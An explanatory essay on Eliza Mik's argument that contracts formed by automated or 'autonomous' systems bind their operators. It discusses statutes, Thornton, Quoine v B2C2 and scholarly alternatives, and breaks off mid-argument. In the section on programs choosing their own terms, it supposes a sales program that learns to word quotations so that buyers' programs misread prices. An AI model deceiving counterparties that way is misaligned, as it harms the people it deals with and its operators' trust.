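# Eliza Mik's "From Automation to Autonomy: Some Non-existent Problems in Contract Law"

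## What is the article about, and what law does it rely on?

In *From Automation to Autonomy: Some Non-existent Problems in Contract Law* (2020), the legal scholar Eliza Mik argues that a business can use computers of any sophistication to make its contracts without raising a doctrinal problem about how those contracts are formed. She holds that the computer's output counts as the statement of the person or company that operates it, however "autonomous" the computer may be.

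The Journal of Contract Law published the article in volume 36, part 3, at pages 205 to 229. A first version on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, dates from 1 May 2020. Mik's abstract limits her claim to contract formation, the stage at which a binding contract comes into existence, which is narrower than the title might suggest. The claim does not cover disputes about what a contract means or whether someone has broken it. She writes that the core principles of contract law have "nearly infinite resistance to technological change", and admits to arguing the point "somewhat stubbornly".

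Mik is a contract and technology lawyer. According to her Chinese University of Hong Kong staff profile, *Prof. Eliza Mik*, she joined its law faculty in January 2021, after the article came out, and had previously taught at Singapore Management University and Melbourne Law School. Before that she worked in-house for software and telecommunications companies in Australia, Poland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Her Sydney doctorate dealt with e-commerce and the automation of transactions. The scepticism in her 2020 article dates back at least to 2011, when she published an article called "The Unimportance of Being Electronic".

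### How a contract comes into being

In common law systems, such as those of England, Australia and the United States, a contract needs an offer, an acceptance, and an intention on both sides to be legally bound. It also needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange, but computers have caused few problems with that requirement. An offer is a proposal on definite terms that the other party can turn into a contract by agreeing. For example, a dealer makes an offer by writing to a collector, "the vase is yours for £500". If the collector writes back "done", they have a contract, and neither can get out of it by changing their mind.

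Under the objective theory of contract, courts mostly judge the parties' intentions by what their words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, rather than by what each party was thinking. The classic statement is Mr Justice Blackburn's in Smith v Hughes (1871), which the textbook *Great Debates in Contract Law* quotes. If someone behaves so that a reasonable person would think he was agreeing, and the other party contracts with him on that belief, he is as bound as if he had meant to agree, "whatever a man's real intention may be". According to the textbook, the rule protects the other party, who may reasonably have relied on appearances.

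The objective rule applies to whether the parties intended to be bound as well as to the terms. In RTS Flexible Systems v Molkerei Alois Müller (2010), Lord Clarke, giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment, asked whether the parties' communications led "objectively to a conclusion that they intended to create legal relations" (quoted in a later judgment on The National Archives website). The High Court of Australia asks what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have taken each side's words and conduct to mean, in a passage from *Toll (FGCT) Pty Ltd v Alphapharm Pty Ltd* (2004) reproduced by Legal Helpdesk Lawyers. Three of that court's judges wrote in 1983 that the objective approach had "command of the field", and Edelman (2016) notes in *Three Issues in Construction of Contracts* that the court has repeated the principle several times since.

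The parties' actual beliefs still matter, because Blackburn's formula requires that the other party actually held the belief that a reasonable person would have formed. American law has a similar double test, as the contracts teacher Hoffman points out in a 2026 post, *Agentic...Zombies?*, which discusses Lucy v. Zehmer. In that case, a man agreed over drinks to sell his farm and later protested that he had been bluffing. The court held him to the sale, but the buyer also had to show that he himself believed the deal was real. A party who knows that the other side did not mean to agree cannot rely on the appearance of an agreement.

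Under the objective theory, a purchasing program's lack of intentions is not an obstacle to forming a contract, because a court looks at the words or acts of the company that runs the program, not at the company's private thoughts. But the theory explains how to read a party's statement only once it is clear whose statement it is. Deciding whose it is requires attribution, which means treating a system's output as the act or statement of a particular person or company.

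### A contract with a car park

Courts took that step without difficulty long before people worried about artificial intelligence. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (decided by the England and Wales Court of Appeal in 1970 and reported in 1971), a man drove to an automatic car park. A notice outside listed the charges and said that cars were parked at the owner's risk. There was no attendant. As he drove up, a light turned from red to green and a machine issued a ticket, which referred in small print to conditions displayed on the premises. Those conditions, posted on a pillar inside, excluded the company's liability for injury to customers. When he returned, he was badly hurt in an accident. The trial judge held both sides equally at fault and awarded him about £3,600. The company appealed, relying on the conditions.

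Lord Denning analysed the transaction as offer and acceptance. The proprietor of an automatic machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. At Shoe Lane, the notice at the entrance contained the offer, and Mr Thornton accepted it when the movement of his car changed the light. The ticket came after the contract was complete, so it could not add any terms. A customer could, at least in theory, hand a ticket back to a booking clerk, but Denning observed that a customer dealing with a machine "may protest to the machine, even swear at it", without any effect.

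The other two judges declined to fix the exact moment of contracting, so Denning's analysis is his own. All three agreed that the company had not given proper notice of its exclusion and dismissed the appeal. The case matters for Mik's subject because everyone involved took the machine's behaviour to be the company's, without argument. The company never suggested that it had no contract with Mr Thornton because no employee knew he was there, and it could hardly have done so, since its whole defence rested on the terms of that contract.

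Thornton is therefore good authority that a business can contract through a machine without knowing about each customer. It is weaker authority on newer systems, because a person at the company had decided every term in advance and put the price on a board.

### Transmitting a statement and generating one

When a person writes an offer and sends it by email, the server only transmits it, and the offer has a human author in the ordinary sense. The car park machine goes a little further by completing contracts that no employee knows about individually, on terms that an employee chose. Mik's abstract concerns the next step, where statements are "not only transmitted but also generated by computers". In a later book chapter, *Contracts Formed Online and ‘by’ Computers* (2023), Mik draws the same line between technologies that help people communicate their intention and technologies that automate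 the whole process of forming a contract.

A hotel group might tell a purchasing program to keep its hotels in linen as cheaply as it can. The program finds a supplier the group has never dealt with, bargains with the supplier's sales program, and agrees to buy 4,000 towels at a price nobody at either company has considered. In Thornton, the business did not know about the particular customer. Here, the people at each company also do not know the terms or who the other side is. If a contract needs an intention to be bound by *these* terms to *this* party, it is hard to identify a person who had that intention when the programs closed the deal.

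The software may well perform the act that creates the contract. A web shop's listing is usually an invitation to customers to make offers, so the customer's order is the offer and the shop's automated reply is the acceptance. Australian legislation likewise treats proposals open to the online public as invitations to make offers, unless the seller clearly indicates an intention to be bound.

Lawyers had already proposed several answers when Mik wrote. Giancaspro (2018), in *That contract your computer made could get you in a legal bind*, reviewed them for "smart contracts", programs that carry out the terms of an agreement and can be coded to enter further agreements. One answer was to treat the program as its creator's legal agent. Giancaspro reported that some English courts had rejected this because a program lacks a human consciousness, while some American courts had treated a program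 as acting with the authority of the person who dispatched it. Another answer was that the further agreement fails because nobody intended it. But he noted that courts judge intention objectively, and that a person who codes a program to make its own decisions may be taken to accept them. The proposals Mik argues against include a bolder one, that the computer should have legal personhood, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name.

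### What the statutes had settled by 2020

Legislatures had dealt with part of the problem about two decades earlier. Whether a contract is valid when no human reviewed it is a separate question from attribution, or whom the contract binds. Suppose a fraudster sets up a purchasing program in the name of a company that knows nothing about it. Even if a statute provides that the lack of human review does not invalidate the resulting orders, the company still has a strong defence that the orders were not its own.

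The fullest American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute drafted for the states to enact. By Hoffman's count, 49 have adopted it, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts the uniform wording as state law. Section 14 of the uniform act covers "electronic agents", its name for programs that start or answer a transaction without an individual's review. They are not agents under agency law, which lets one person bind another by acting within a given authority. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A program and a person can also form a contract.

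The statute is very clear on validity. The drafters' official comment adds that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine." On this view, the human intention is real, but it lies in the decision to set the program going, which is earlier and more general than the deal.

The Act is less consistent about attribution. Section 14 refers to the electronic agents "of the parties", which presupposes that each program already belongs to somebody. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment explains that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which it describes as a tool. In one of the drafters' examples, a computer is programmed to order goods when stock falls within set parameters, and its purchase order is attributed to its owner. Their stated aim was to prevent anyone from attributing the record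 to the machine instead of the person operating or programming it. But the same comment disclaims any change to existing rules of attribution. In the prefatory note, the drafters write that machines will bind their users, but also that attribution is a matter for law outside the Act. The best way to reconcile these passages is to assume that the drafters thought existing law already attributed such records to the user, and saw no need to replace it.

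In their comment on the definition of "electronic agent", the drafters assumed a program that works within preset instructions. But they allowed that artificial intelligence might produce programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", which could even write new instructions for themselves, and they suggested that courts could then read the definition accordingly. So the drafters wrote their comment on intention, which suits Mik's argument very well, with the simpler kind of program in mind, and expected judges to work out how the law applies to autonomous ones.

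Congress passed the E-SIGN Act a year later, codified in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Its definition of an electronic agent is similar to the uniform act's, as is its rule that no one can deny a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents took part in forming it. The federal rule applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain when an action is attributable, so a court has to settle that under some other law before it can apply the rule. E-SIGN also lets a state that has enacted the uniform act replace the federal rules with its own, which makes the state text more important in most of the country.

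Hoffman reads both statutes more boldly, as enacting a rule that attributes whatever a program does to its operator. An ordinary case under the uniform act would seem to end that way. But this reading goes too far for E-SIGN, because E-SIGN's rule depends on attribution and so cannot also establish it.

Australia's provision is narrower still. Section 15C of the federal *Electronic Transactions Act 1999*, added in 2011, covers contracts between an automated system and a person or between two automated systems. Neither kind fails "on the sole ground" that no human being checked the system's separate steps or the resulting contract. A party can still object on any other ground, including that the message was somebody else's. The section applies only where the law of an Australian state or territory governs the contract and that state or territory has no substantially similar provision.

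Section 15 of the Act contains an attribution rule, but it does not fill the gap. It applies for the purposes of Commonwealth laws, and the provision that extends several neighbouring sections to contracts omits it. Even if it applied to contracts, it would bind the apparent sender of a message only if they sent or authorised it, and the dispute is about whether a company "sent" or "authorised" an order that its software devised overnight. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law did not produce a model law on automated contracting until 2024. In 2020 an Australian court would have had to rely on the general law of contract, as Mik does.

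## Why does Mik say that autonomy changes nothing?

Mik argues that a court deciding whether a contract exists looks at the statement the counterparty received, so it does not matter whether the computer that produced the statement followed a fixed rule or worked out its own.

In her abstract in the Journal of Contract Law, Mik starts from the "assumption" that no degree of sophistication justifies the "emancipation" of the computer. She wants lawyers to discard every theory built on "autonomy", a concept she calls ill-defined. A podcast summary, Tech & Law Digest's *When AI Signs the Contract* (2026), lists three theories she rejects, which it labels separation, agency and anthropomorphization. It also mentions three arguments for attributing a system's output to its operator, but does not set them out. The argument below for her conclusion is therefore a reconstruction from the objective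 theory of contract, her abstracts and her later papers, and her own steps may differ.

### An order that nobody saw

Suppose a factory runs a purchasing program that sends messages in the factory's name. The factory's buyers wrote the program's first rules, but the program has since rewritten them based on past prices and deliveries. One night a supplier new to the factory emails an offer of 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and the program replies that the factory accepts. No employee sees either message. The price is fair that night, but by the end of the week widgets cost 60 cents each, and the factory's managers would rather not have a contract.

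The example is a variation on one in Allen and Widdison's *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996). In their version, the seller's computer quotes a price from a formula it has evolved itself. They used "autonomous" to mean that a computer can learn from experience and change its own instructions.

Words of offer and acceptance were easy to find in the exchange, but it was harder to say whose intention the acceptance expressed. It might be the computer's, but a computer cannot be a party to a contract. It might be the trader's, but the trader never knew about the deal. Or it might be the trader's intention as stored in the program, but the program had reached its decision by itself. The theories that Mik opposes are attempts to solve this puzzle.

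### The computer as a party

One possible solution is to give the program legal personhood. Taken literally, this would make the widget order a contract between the supplier and the program, so the factory would owe nothing and the supplier could sue only a program that has no money. A milder version would treat the program as a person acting as the factory's agent, so the order could still bind the factory.

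Allen and Widdison considered three grounds for treating a computer as a legal person. One is moral, since a self-conscious machine might deserve rights. They set this aside because they were concerned with protecting the people who trade through a computer, and the computer has nothing at stake. They found the social ground more persuasive. People already say that a chess computer plays chess on its own, and they may come to say that a trading computer makes agreements on its own. They thought that once a computer showed the kind of trading strategy a person has, the legal system would come under pressure to treat it as a person, as had happened with corporations.

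Their remaining argument was convenience, but the proposal had practical problems. Courts treat a ship as a kind of legal person so that people with claims arising from its business can have it arrested, and it is usually obvious which ship is meant. It is much harder to say what the legal person is when a program's code and hardware may be in several places under different people's care. A public register could solve that problem, at a cost, but registering a computer would not give its owners the limited liability that registering a company does. Traders willing to go to the trouble of registering could just as well sign an agreement with each other about computer-made orders.

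Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, found one real argument for personhood. If a program did something nobody could have foreseen, treating it as a separate person would spare the operator a liability the operator could not have prevented. He still rejected the idea because he thought lawyers could deal with such cases without personifying a device that was no more a moral agent than a toaster. Chopra and White, however, argue for the legal personhood of artificial agents in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Linarelli, according to a review in the online journal Jotwell, would let artificial general intelligences make contracts for themselves, but only once they have the cognitive architecture of humans.

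Mik rules out legal personhood for programs at the start and calls this an assumption. But her position on contract formation also supplies an argument against personhood. Personhood is meant to save contracts like the widget order, which might otherwise fail because no party intended them. If the order already binds the factory, personhood is unnecessary, and the supplier is much better off with the factory as its debtor than with a program. *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a Stanford article about legal responsibility for AI more generally, similarly argues that attribution along the lines of agency law serves the practical purpose of personhood without granting it.

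### No intention, no contract

The opposite response to the puzzle is that the widget order is not a contract, because a human intention must lie behind each offer and acceptance. Allen and Widdison thought existing doctrine required this. A vending machine meets this requirement because its mechanism embodies the owner's intention to sell certain goods at a certain price. A program with a price limit that only the trader can change also meets it, but a program that rewrites its own instructions does not. On this view, the factory and the supplier owe each other nothing, so the factory can abandon the order because the price fell, just as the supplier could have if the price had risen.

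Allen and Widdison disliked this result because whether the factory had to pay would depend on whether its program had rewritten its own rules, which the supplier could not see and probably did not care about. They expected courts to relax the requirement instead, so that a trader's general intention to honour whatever the computer agreed to would be enough. They compared this with the rule that a signature normally binds people who have not read the contract. They admitted the comparison was imperfect, because someone who signs an unread document at least knows she is making a contract, and the factory's managers did not.

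With the requirement relaxed, the widget order binds the factory. Mik reaches the same result, but disagrees with Allen and Widdison, who wrote that the law had to change to get there. Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, complains that legal scholarship "recycles" the invalidity theory every couple of years, and traces it partly to a misunderstanding of the role of mental states in forming a contract.

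That diagnosis fits Allen and Widdison quite well. They first read the words of the acceptance objectively, as a court would, and found that they showed an intention to agree. Then they asked whose intention it really was and looked for an actual state of mind. The rule in Smith v Hughes makes that search unnecessary, because it holds people to the agreement that their conduct conveys. Mik's argument is the stronger one, provided that the acceptance counts as the factory's conduct.

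An American case that Allen and Widdison discuss, State Farm v Bockhorst (1972), shows a court reaching the same result with ordinary doctrine. A motorist let his car insurance lapse, killed a pedestrian, and then sent a cheque asking the insurer to reinstate his policy retroactively. The insurer's agent warned the company, but the clerks could not enter the accident because nobody had programmed the computer to deal with it, and the computer later issued a notice that the policy was back in force. The court held the insurer to the notice and attributed the error to the people who controlled the computer. That reasoning is easier to apply when clerks have left out something important than when nobody has made an error and a program has reached a deal on its own.

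### Software under agency law

Kerr thought lawyers wrongly assumed that they had to either make the program a legal person or treat everything it does as the operator's own act. He pointed to ancient Rome, where slaves were not legal persons but conducted much of the city's commerce and could make contracts for their masters. He wanted modern legislators to avoid a flaw in the Roman rules, which let a master who had not authorised a deal hold the other party to it without being bound himself.

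Kerr thought modern agency law was a better model, partly because it requires so little of the agent. A child too young to make a particular contract for himself can still make it for an adult principal, because only the principal's intention counts. Kerr accepted that agency law applies only to legal persons, so a legislature would have to deem programs to be agents for this purpose. He wanted to borrow only the rules governing the principal's relations with outsiders, because a program cannot owe its operator the duties that a human agent owes. Chopra and White also apply agency doctrine to artificial agents and their contracts, and discuss personhood later in their book.

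Under agency law, whether the widget order bound the factory would depend on the program's authority. If the factory had set the program up to buy components at market prices, the order would bind the factory. If the factory had barred it from dealing with new suppliers, the supplier would have to show that the factory had nevertheless made the program appear to have authority. Kerr valued this kind of limit. He imagined a program that weighs low stocks, scarce warehouse space and a preference for certain suppliers, and makes a purchase that is perfectly logical but that its operator never wanted. Without a limiting principle, he warned, programs would have "an unlimited power to bind those who use them".

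Tech & Law Digest lists agency among the theories that Mik rejects. She probably rejects it because agency law deals with two people, one of whom speaks for the other, whereas here there is only the factory and a message it sent by machine. Ooi (2018), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, also relies on the objective theory and objects that the agency approach "ascribes unrealistic characteristics to software".

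Neither objection fully answers Kerr, who knew that programs are not persons and proposed a deliberate fiction to get the limits that come with authority. A better reply is that contract law has its own limits, chiefly the rules on mistake, and that an operator may not need a second set. The choice between Kerr's approach and Mik's hardly matters for an ordinary purchase at a fair price, since both would hold the factory to the contract.

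### How the order comes to bind the factory

The supplier's email is an offer because it names the goods, the quantity and the price. The reply came from the factory's address, in the factory's name, and accepted those terms without changing them. The supplier took it as the factory's agreement, as a reasonable supplier would.

The reply also has to be the factory's own statement. It is, because the factory set up the program to send such replies in order to buy components. The statement could not plausibly be anyone else's, since the program cannot own widgets or owe money, and the firm that wrote the software never offered to buy any. The factory's managers did not know about the deal, but the objective theory disregards their private thoughts. So the factory owes $1,000 and the supplier owes 1,000 widgets. The result would have been the same if the program had never rewritten any of its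 rules, because the supplier would have received the same email.

Kerr anticipated this argument and thought it failed. He accepted that the objective theory works where a machine merely mediates a deal. But he argued that when a program makes an offer its operator neither knew about nor predicted, the conduct is the program's, so the operator has not conducted himself in a way that would make a reasonable person think he was agreeing.

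This objection is serious because it concerns attribution, which the objective theory does not supply. But I think it fails in the widget case, because the factory did act when it put a program to work answering suppliers in its name. A supplier cannot know which replies the managers predicted, so those predictions cannot determine what a reasonable supplier would believe.

Later in the same article, Kerr himself gives a good reason for attribution. The operator is best able to control the risk of unexpected orders, and liability encourages operators to program and monitor their systems carefully. Allen and Widdison add that, in fairness, a trader who uses a computer to benefit from other people's promises should accept the burden of the agreements the computer makes. These are policy arguments, and Mik's thesis seems to need something like them to settle attribution.

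Kerr raised another difficulty, about deals between two programs. The rule in Smith v Hughes requires the other party to have held a belief, but if the supplier's side were automated too, nobody there would have believed anything when the deal closed. The American statutes avoid this problem by allowing two programs to form a contract without any individual's knowledge. Where no such statute applies, a court could point to the supplier's staff, who rely on the order when they pack the widgets, or could judge both companies only by their outward acts. Either approach would modestly extend the old rule, so Mik's phrase about "nearly infinite resistance" to technological change is slightly overstated.

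Mik has since restated her position in more practical terms. In *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2022), she warns that there would be considerable uncertainty if people could disown the statements on a screen as the product of "mindless computer operations". The widget supplier, for instance, would have to investigate the factory's software before it could safely ship anything. In the 2025 chapter, she summarizes the principle as "what matters is the output of the computation - not the computation itself".

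Mik's claim covers only formation, so the factory and the supplier could still dispute what grade of widget they had agreed on, or whether a late delivery excuses payment. In the 2022 article, she also limits the claim to the common law of contract.

### Does the argument need computers to be unintelligent?

Mik has a low opinion of computers, and a word like "mindless" suggests that her thesis rests on it. In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik (2026) asks whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can draft contracts. She writes that they "cannot reason" and tend to reproduce the word patterns most common in their training text.

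Mik illustrates the point with Bender and Koller's story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. The octopus learns to imitate their messages but cannot follow instructions for building a coconut catapult, because it has never encountered a coconut or a catapult. Mik argues that a language model asked for a contract to ship coconuts is in the same position, because it does not understand what coconuts are or how they spoil.

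AI proofs from later in 2026 contradict the general claim about reasoning. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture, a famous open problem until then, concerns how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimisation problems. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Recombining popular phrases would not produce such a construction. Mik's narrower point that a good draft depends on the circumstances of the deal still stands, but it also applies to human lawyers.

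The 2020 thesis does not depend on the mistaken claim. In the same 2026 paper, Mik writes that the objective theory is "indifferent to the technical provenance of the text", and that people who sign a generated document without reading it are normally bound by it. She believes that the models cannot reason and that this does not affect whether the parties have a contract, but she could give up the first belief and keep the second. However, the paper supports her thesis about automated deals only indirectly, because it concerns documents that people sign. A person who signs knows that a contract is being made, and the widget order involves no equivalent act.

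Suppose the factory's program in the widget order understands the offer perfectly and reasons about the market better than any human buyer. The supplier still receives the same email from the same factory. If the decision-maker's intelligence could break the link between the decision and the company, no company could buy anything through a clever employee. So the thesis holds however intelligent the system is, at least for systems that somebody operates.

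Greater intelligence does strengthen the case for Kerr's approach. Agency law makes an employer responsible for an employee's deals only if they fall within the employee's actual or apparent authority. The more a program resembles an employee, the odder it seems to protect the factory less from its program's deals than from its purchasing clerk's.

A program that traded with its own money and for its own benefit would be a harder case, because a court would have no operator to attribute its statements to. Allen and Widdison noted that the computer in their example did not trade on its own account. Mik excludes this possibility by assuming that no computer should be emancipated, so the rules of contract formation provide no argument against changing the law to allow such programs.

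## What happens when the system makes a contract its operator did not want?

If a system's output counts as the operator's own statement, so do the system's errors. The widget order in the last section was a fair bargain that the factory came to regret. Suppose instead that an error in the program's price data leads it to accept an offer of 1,000 widgets at $100 each, when the going rate is $1. On Mik's argument, this acceptance is also the factory's statement, so the factory appears to owe $100,000 for $1,000 worth of widgets.

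### Is it too harsh to treat software as a tool?

Ooi argues that the "mere tools" theory, which treats software as a means of communication like a telephone, is too harsh because it binds people to the results of any malfunction. For software that generates its own terms instead of relaying a person's decision, he would extend the objective theory, so that people who choose to deal through a program agree in advance to any contract it makes within preset limits. He would treat any result the operator did not intend as a mistake.

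The relevant doctrine is unilateral mistake, an error by one party about a term. Under Ooi's rule, the factory would have to honour the $100 price unless the supplier knew that something had gone wrong. One of his two summaries of the rule requires the supplier to have known of the mistake, while the other requires only that the supplier objectively had reason to believe there was one. The difference would matter at $3 a widget, a price that an honest but inattentive supplier might not question.

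Mik's position is closer to Ooi's than the phrase "mere tools" suggests. A party can still plead mistake when the system's acceptance counts as that party's own statement, since people also make mistakes with typewriters and telephones. Her 2020 article reportedly treats operators as protected where the mistake is apparent or contractual intention is lacking. *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (2019), a blog post Mik wrote with the law professor Kelvin Low, discusses a Singapore case that illustrates this. A retailer advertised a laser printer online for S$66 instead of S$3,854, and the buyers ordered hundreds. The price on the website was the retailer's own statement, but the buyers knew it was an error, so they had no contract.

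On either view, a supplier who knows the price of widgets cannot collect $100,000. Ooi and Mik disagree mainly about whether the objective theory needs extending to reach this result. But both rely on somebody at the supplier noticing the error, and there may be no such person if the supplier also sells through a program.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and accounted for about 98% of the market-making trades on it. Market-makers are dealers who keep offers to buy and sell constantly available. Quoine's "Quoter" program placed orders using prices it collected from other exchanges.

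B2C2, an English trading company, traded on the exchange through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen foresaw that the list of orders might one day be empty, which would stop the software from working, so he programmed it to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each. In April 2017 the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

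On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders, but no warning appeared because the alert for such faults was switched off. Over the next six days the number of existing orders fell. On 19 April the exchange's software used the few orders left to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best prices available, which included those of B2C2's fallback orders. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

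Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and the court found no term that allowed Quoine to cancel. Quoine's main remaining argument was that its two customers had bought by mistake, so their contracts with B2C2 could not stand.

Neither B2C2 nor the customers knew in advance that the trades would happen, or at what price. The court drew on Lord Denning's analysis in Thornton and held that the contracts still formed when one program's offer met the other's acceptance. The case supports Mik on this point, but the judges disagreed about how the law of mistake applied.

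### Whose knowledge counts, and when?

Singapore law has two versions of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

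Four of the five judges rejected Quoine's argument, for two reasons. One was that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. The court relied on Smith v Hughes, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The trainer's mistake about the age of the oats could not undo the sale, even if the farmer knew of it. To undo it, the trainer had to have believed that the farmer was *promising* old oats. Quoine's customers had orders in the market to buy at the best available price, and they got it. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

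The other reason was that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge. Since no person had taken part in the trades, the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was acting to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect his company, and never saw a real possibility that anyone would pay it. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning, after the trades had been made.

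Mik and Low had criticised the trial judge for using a similar test. They said that a programmer can hardly know about a mistake that has not happened yet, so the test would reduce the doctrine "to a vanishing point" in automated trading. They preferred to ask what the parties would have known if they had met to make the deal in person. The appeal judges answered them by name, about two months before the first version of Mik's 2020 article. The majority replied that programmers do not have to predict the specific mistake, because the court asks whether they foresaw a *type* of mistake. Anyone who learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it also has the necessary knowledge. The majority called the imaginary meeting "wholly artificial", since the parties had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms.

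Lord Mance dissented. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but he would have undone the trades in equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades were anything but the result of a fundamental error, and Boonen's email made it obvious that none could. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them should not have to accept the results of every obvious malfunction. If a mouse ate through the cable to the Quoter program, for example, nobody would be at fault and B2C2 would still get its windfall. He preferred equity to the common law because in equity a court can refuse to undo a trade if someone else has bought the coins in good faith.

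The majority's rule offers certainty, and an exchange can write its own rule for freak prices. Quoine had tried to do so in a risk statement, but it posted the statement online without telling users that it changed their contract. Mance's test is better suited to mistakes between programs. Under the majority's rule, an operator who has not thought about errors keeps the money, however absurd the price, because the majority's answer to Mik and Low helps only against a programmer who set out to profit from errors or someone who spots a mistake in time, and trades that take milliseconds leave little time to spot one.

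The split poses a difficulty for Mik's claim that contract formation has no doctrinal problem. The majority treated common-law mistake as a matter of offer and acceptance, so if one party knows that the other is wrong about a term, they have not agreed. On that explanation, how to judge a program's "knowledge" is a question about formation, and the judges disagreed about it. Mance saw mistake as an exception that courts make for the sake of justice, which would be less of a difficulty for Mik's view.

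### Programs that choose their own terms

The majority repeatedly relied on the fact that both sides' programs were "deterministic", meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input and could not develop their own responses to new conditions. A court can trace a strange price from such a program back to the person who chose it. Boonen had typed in the figure of 10 bitcoin and could explain why. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might "be said to have a mind of its own".

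The court's method was workable because a person had chosen the system's response. Whether a system is "deterministic" is therefore not quite the right test. A trained neural network can give the same output every time for the same input, even though nobody selected that output and nobody may be able to explain it.

Suppose a supplier's sales program learns from past deals that some buyers' programs confuse the price of one item with the price of a box, and starts wording its quotations to encourage this. Nobody at the supplier intended this or knows about it. A court that looked only for a guilty programmer would find none, and the buyers would have to pay. They might do better if an employee had noticed the pattern and let it continue, but that rule would give the supplier a reason not to check what its program was doing. Mance's test would work as well here as it did for Boonen's software,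 because it depends on how a reasonable trader would see the deal. *Quoine* does not bind a court to either approach for a program of this kind.

Lauren Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* discusses such systems and separates algorithms that work as mere tools from those that work as artificial agents, according to how predictable and complex their tasks are. The hardest cases for contract law are "black box" agents that choose terms. Scholz's *Toward a Consumer Contract Law for an Algorithmic Age* describes these as algorithms whose decision procedures people cannot understand before the program runs and often cannot work out afterwards. A trading firm may use one because it finds deals no human analyst would have thought of, so the firm can hardly complain that it did not foresee a particular deal.

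Scholz would enforce these contracts between businesses by treating the algorithm as the company's "constructive agent", so that its acts indicate the company's intent. Companies would then have a reason to settle in advance who bears the risk of errors. For an unwanted order, this has much the same result as Mik's attribution. But agency law also normally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. If courts borrowed that rule too, an operator might be treated as knowing of a mistake because its program held data showing that a price was 250 times the market rate. That would fill the gap in the majority's test, but courts would have to decide what it means for a program to know something.

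Scholz is more cautious about consumers, who have little control over the terms and may be dealing with an algorithm that has detailed data about their weaknesses. Scholz suggests that doctrines such as undue influence, which protects people whose free will another party has overcome, could make some of these contracts unenforceable. So the consumer may be the one who did not want the contract, and attributing it to the operator does not help them.

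Herbosch (2023), in *Contracting with Artificial Intelligence*, compares how various legal systems treat the intent to contract when an AI system makes a contract its user did not foresee. He concludes that lawyers often state the intent requirement too generally and apply it loosely, and that, read more carefully, it does not prevent such contracts from being formed. This extends Mik's conclusion beyond the common law. Zhai, in *Autonomous systems*, likewise sees no need for a special regime for unexpected outputs. On Herbosch's reading, an operator cannot escape a contract merely because nobody foresaw it, and still needs a ground such as mistake.

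### Twelve thousand orders in a weekend

Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, wrote a 2026 paper about AI agents that buy and sell. The American Arbitration Association, which McCormack heads, published it. According to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the association's introduction to the paper, courts will have to use doctrines designed for other purposes, with costly and unpredictable results. The association provides arbitration, so it has an interest in that forecast, but one of the paper's examples is a good test of the law whether or not the forecast is right.

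Hoffman describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad authority. Over a weekend, the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause requiring the company to indemnify the supplier, which means covering certain losses the supplier suffers. On Monday, the company's staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman has also used this example to answer James Toomey's doubts about contracts between language models.

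The first step is to decide whose statements the orders are. As with the widgets, they are the company's own, including the indemnity clause, so the company cannot keep the prices it likes and attribute the indemnity to the software.

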